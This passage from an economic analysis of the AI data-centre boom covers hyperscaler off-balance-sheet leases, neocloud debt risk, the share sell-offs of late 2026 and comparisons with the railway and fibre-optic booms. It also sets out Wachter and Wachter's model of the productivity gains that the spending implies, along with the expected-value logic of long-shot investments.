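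Meta's balance sheet looks better because accounting rules let it leave out both the later rents and the guarantee. In return, Meta pays higher rent, since the venture borrowed at 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, with $660 billion of that off their balance sheets.

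Neoclouds usually carry more of the risk themselves. A neocloud borrows to buy chips and rents them to a hyperscaler or an AI developer for a few years. If demand falls, the hyperscaler can let the contract lapse and move its work to its own machines. The neocloud still owes the debt, and the chips securing it have lost value because other tenants are leaving too. Cleary Gottlieb advises investors in sites leased to financially weaker neoclouds to ask for a guarantee from a parent company or a hyperscaler. Such a guarantee would move the loss to whichever company gives it, so hyperscalers' exposure depends on contract terms that outsiders rarely see.

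### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, which was 11.9% below its October record. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributes the sell-off mainly to expensive borrowing and to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections two days earlier, which made governments more likely to pause data-centre construction.

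The bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave rose to a record. By then, CoreWeave and its rival Nebius had lost at least half of their market value in a month.

The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, fell more than 4% on 25 November, as part of a weeks-long slide, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Stocks fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that Oracle's shares reached their lowest level in more than three years. Nvidia fell 7.8% that day, but because it was late with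 its quarterly accounts, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive about suspected chip smuggling.

Of the reported reasons for these falls, only OpenAI's shortfall gives much evidence about customer demand. Even then, not all AI companies' shares fell. The Philadelphia index of chip shares fell 6.4% on 4 December, but Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, according to China's National Business Daily.

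Falling share prices can still leave companies short of money. A neocloud whose shares have halved must sell twice as many to raise the same amount, just as lenders are demanding more interest. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02% on 4 December, down from more than 5.3% at one point in October. A data centre that returns 10% therefore offers investors only about five percentage points more than government bonds for accepting its risks.

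### Railways and fibre

The American railways attracted users, but many of the first owners lost their money anyway. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, and income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Wachter and Wachter stress that the network kept growing until 1916, when it reached 254,000 miles, and that most of the later abandonment came after cars and motorways had taken over. This is a fair defence of the technology, but it leaves out what happened to the investors. In the depression that began in 1893, companies that owned roughly a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt.

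The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was faster and ended worse. Telecoms executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Many companies laid cable along the same routes, and by 2002 customers were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Traffic kept doubling, and cheap capacity later helped video streaming to spread, but most of the benefit went to customers and the networks' second owners.

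Traffic doubled every year, which is extraordinary growth by normal standards but was too slow for companies that had borrowed on the expectation of 12-fold growth. The same could happen with AI. If sales quadrupled by 2030, it would be one of the fastest expansions in business history, but they would reach only $600 billion, far short of the $1.6 trillion in the growth table.

A failed AI company would leave less for later users than failed fibre companies did, unless those users arrived while its chips were still useful. Fibre lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end of an old cable makes it carry far more data. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the campus's $8.2 billion cost, and most of it will be out of date within about six years. Someone who bought the site cheaply in 2032 would get a good building and a grid connection but mostly old machines. The power supply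 would keep more of its value because, as McKinsey notes, the grid needs new plants anyway to replace 50 to 75 gigawatts of capacity that will probably retire by 2030.

Unlike the fibre boom, the AI boom also has customers who want the capacity now. Owners of fibre in 2001 had cable that nobody used, while Anthropic paid a premium for short-term computing in 2026. But some of that capacity is used for training rather than for serving paying customers.

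The companies building data centres are also richer than the fibre companies were, most of which had little income apart from the networks they were building. Analysts expect Alphabet's return on invested capital to fall from 51% in 2025 to about 36% in 2030, Reuters reports, which is still several times the return on most investments. Alphabet could write off a large part of its AI spending and survive, though that money would still be lost. Neoclouds, which depend on borrowed money, look much more like the fibre companies. The hyperscalers' cash flows are also eroding, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing*, which quotes the analyst Harrison Rolfes. He expects 2028 to 2030 to be revealing because more capacity will open then.

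Van Nieuwerburgh takes a middle position in a Columbia Business School article. He says that investors in big building booms often take on too much debt and that many projects then go bust, but that going bust doesn't make a project unproductive.

### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending to work out what those companies must expect, whereas most analysts estimate demand and then ask whether it justifies the spending. In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. If the productivity of the AI sector rises 2.7-fold, the best amount of equipment also rises 2.7-fold. A jump in equipment therefore shows how much companies believe productivity has risen.

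The 2.7 comes from a short calculation. Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. The companies' actual and forecast spending from 2024 through 2027 comes to $2,452 billion:

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out equipment in the first year | $155 billion |
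| Raising the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion | $1,047 billion |
| Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years | $1,250 billion |
| Total | $2,452 billion |

The new stock is 2.7 times the old one. The return investors require doesn't affect this ratio, because it is the same before and after the jump.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than estimating it from data.

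| Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The first row assumes that AI has already made the sector 2.7 times as productive. Companies would have enough equipment and would mostly replace what wore out, so their yearly spending would fall to about 40% of the $1.09 trillion estimated for 2027. Chip makers and builders could lose more than half of their hyperscaler sales even if the investment had been a good one.

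The model also implies that the AI sector's yearly output will rise from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. That increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is ten times what customers now pay through OpenAI and Anthropic. The model defines the sector broadly, so advertising and ordinary cloud services could account for some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

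The main objection, which Wachter and Wachter raise themselves, is that spending shows what managers believe, not what customers will pay. A similar calculation in 1999 would have correctly shown that fibre companies expected an enormous rise in traffic, but not whether they were right to expect it.

Companies may also spend because their rivals do. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will bring the winner $1 trillion in profit. If each correctly puts its chance of winning at one in five, each can justify spending up to $200 billion, and together they could spend the entire prize. If each thinks its chance is two in five, they could spend $2 trillion. Wachter and Wachter tried to allow for this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity jumps needed to justify their spending then range from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. These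 figures don't show whether the companies' combined spending is justified, because five companies can't all be the only survivor.

Managers can also be too cautious, and their spending then understates what AI will do. The model can't distinguish caution from panic. Wachter and Wachter write that if the boom fails to materialise, it will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

### When a small chance is enough

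Spending can be reasonable even if it will probably lose money. Suppose a $10 billion data centre has a one-in-ten chance of earning $150 billion, in today's money, and otherwise earns $4 billion. Investors would probably lose 60% of their money, but the average result would be $18.6 billion. The investment would be worth making if the chance of earning $150 billion were above about 4%.

The same reasoning applies in Wachter and Wachter's model, where a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 raises the optimal stock of equipment beforehand from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. A company without machines couldn't profit from the jump. For the years after 2030, they infer from share prices a chance of about 4% a year, which justifies only about 6% more equipment than no chance would. A small chance justifies heavy spending only when the payoff is many times the cost, and that payoff is the profit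 competition leaves for the equipment's owner, not the value of AI to its users.

The same data centre should look much worse to lenders. A fund that lends the whole $10 billion for a year at 10% interest gets back $11 billion if the long shot succeeds and $4 billion if it fails, or $4.7 billion on average. Shareholders would keep the other $139 billion from a success. A loan like this makes sense only with a guarantee from a company that could pay after a failure, as Meta has given for Hyperion.

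Investors usually make long shots safer by holding many of them. This works for drug research because one medicine's failure has little to do with the next, but it works badly for AI data centres because a fall in demand for computing would hit nearly all of them at once.
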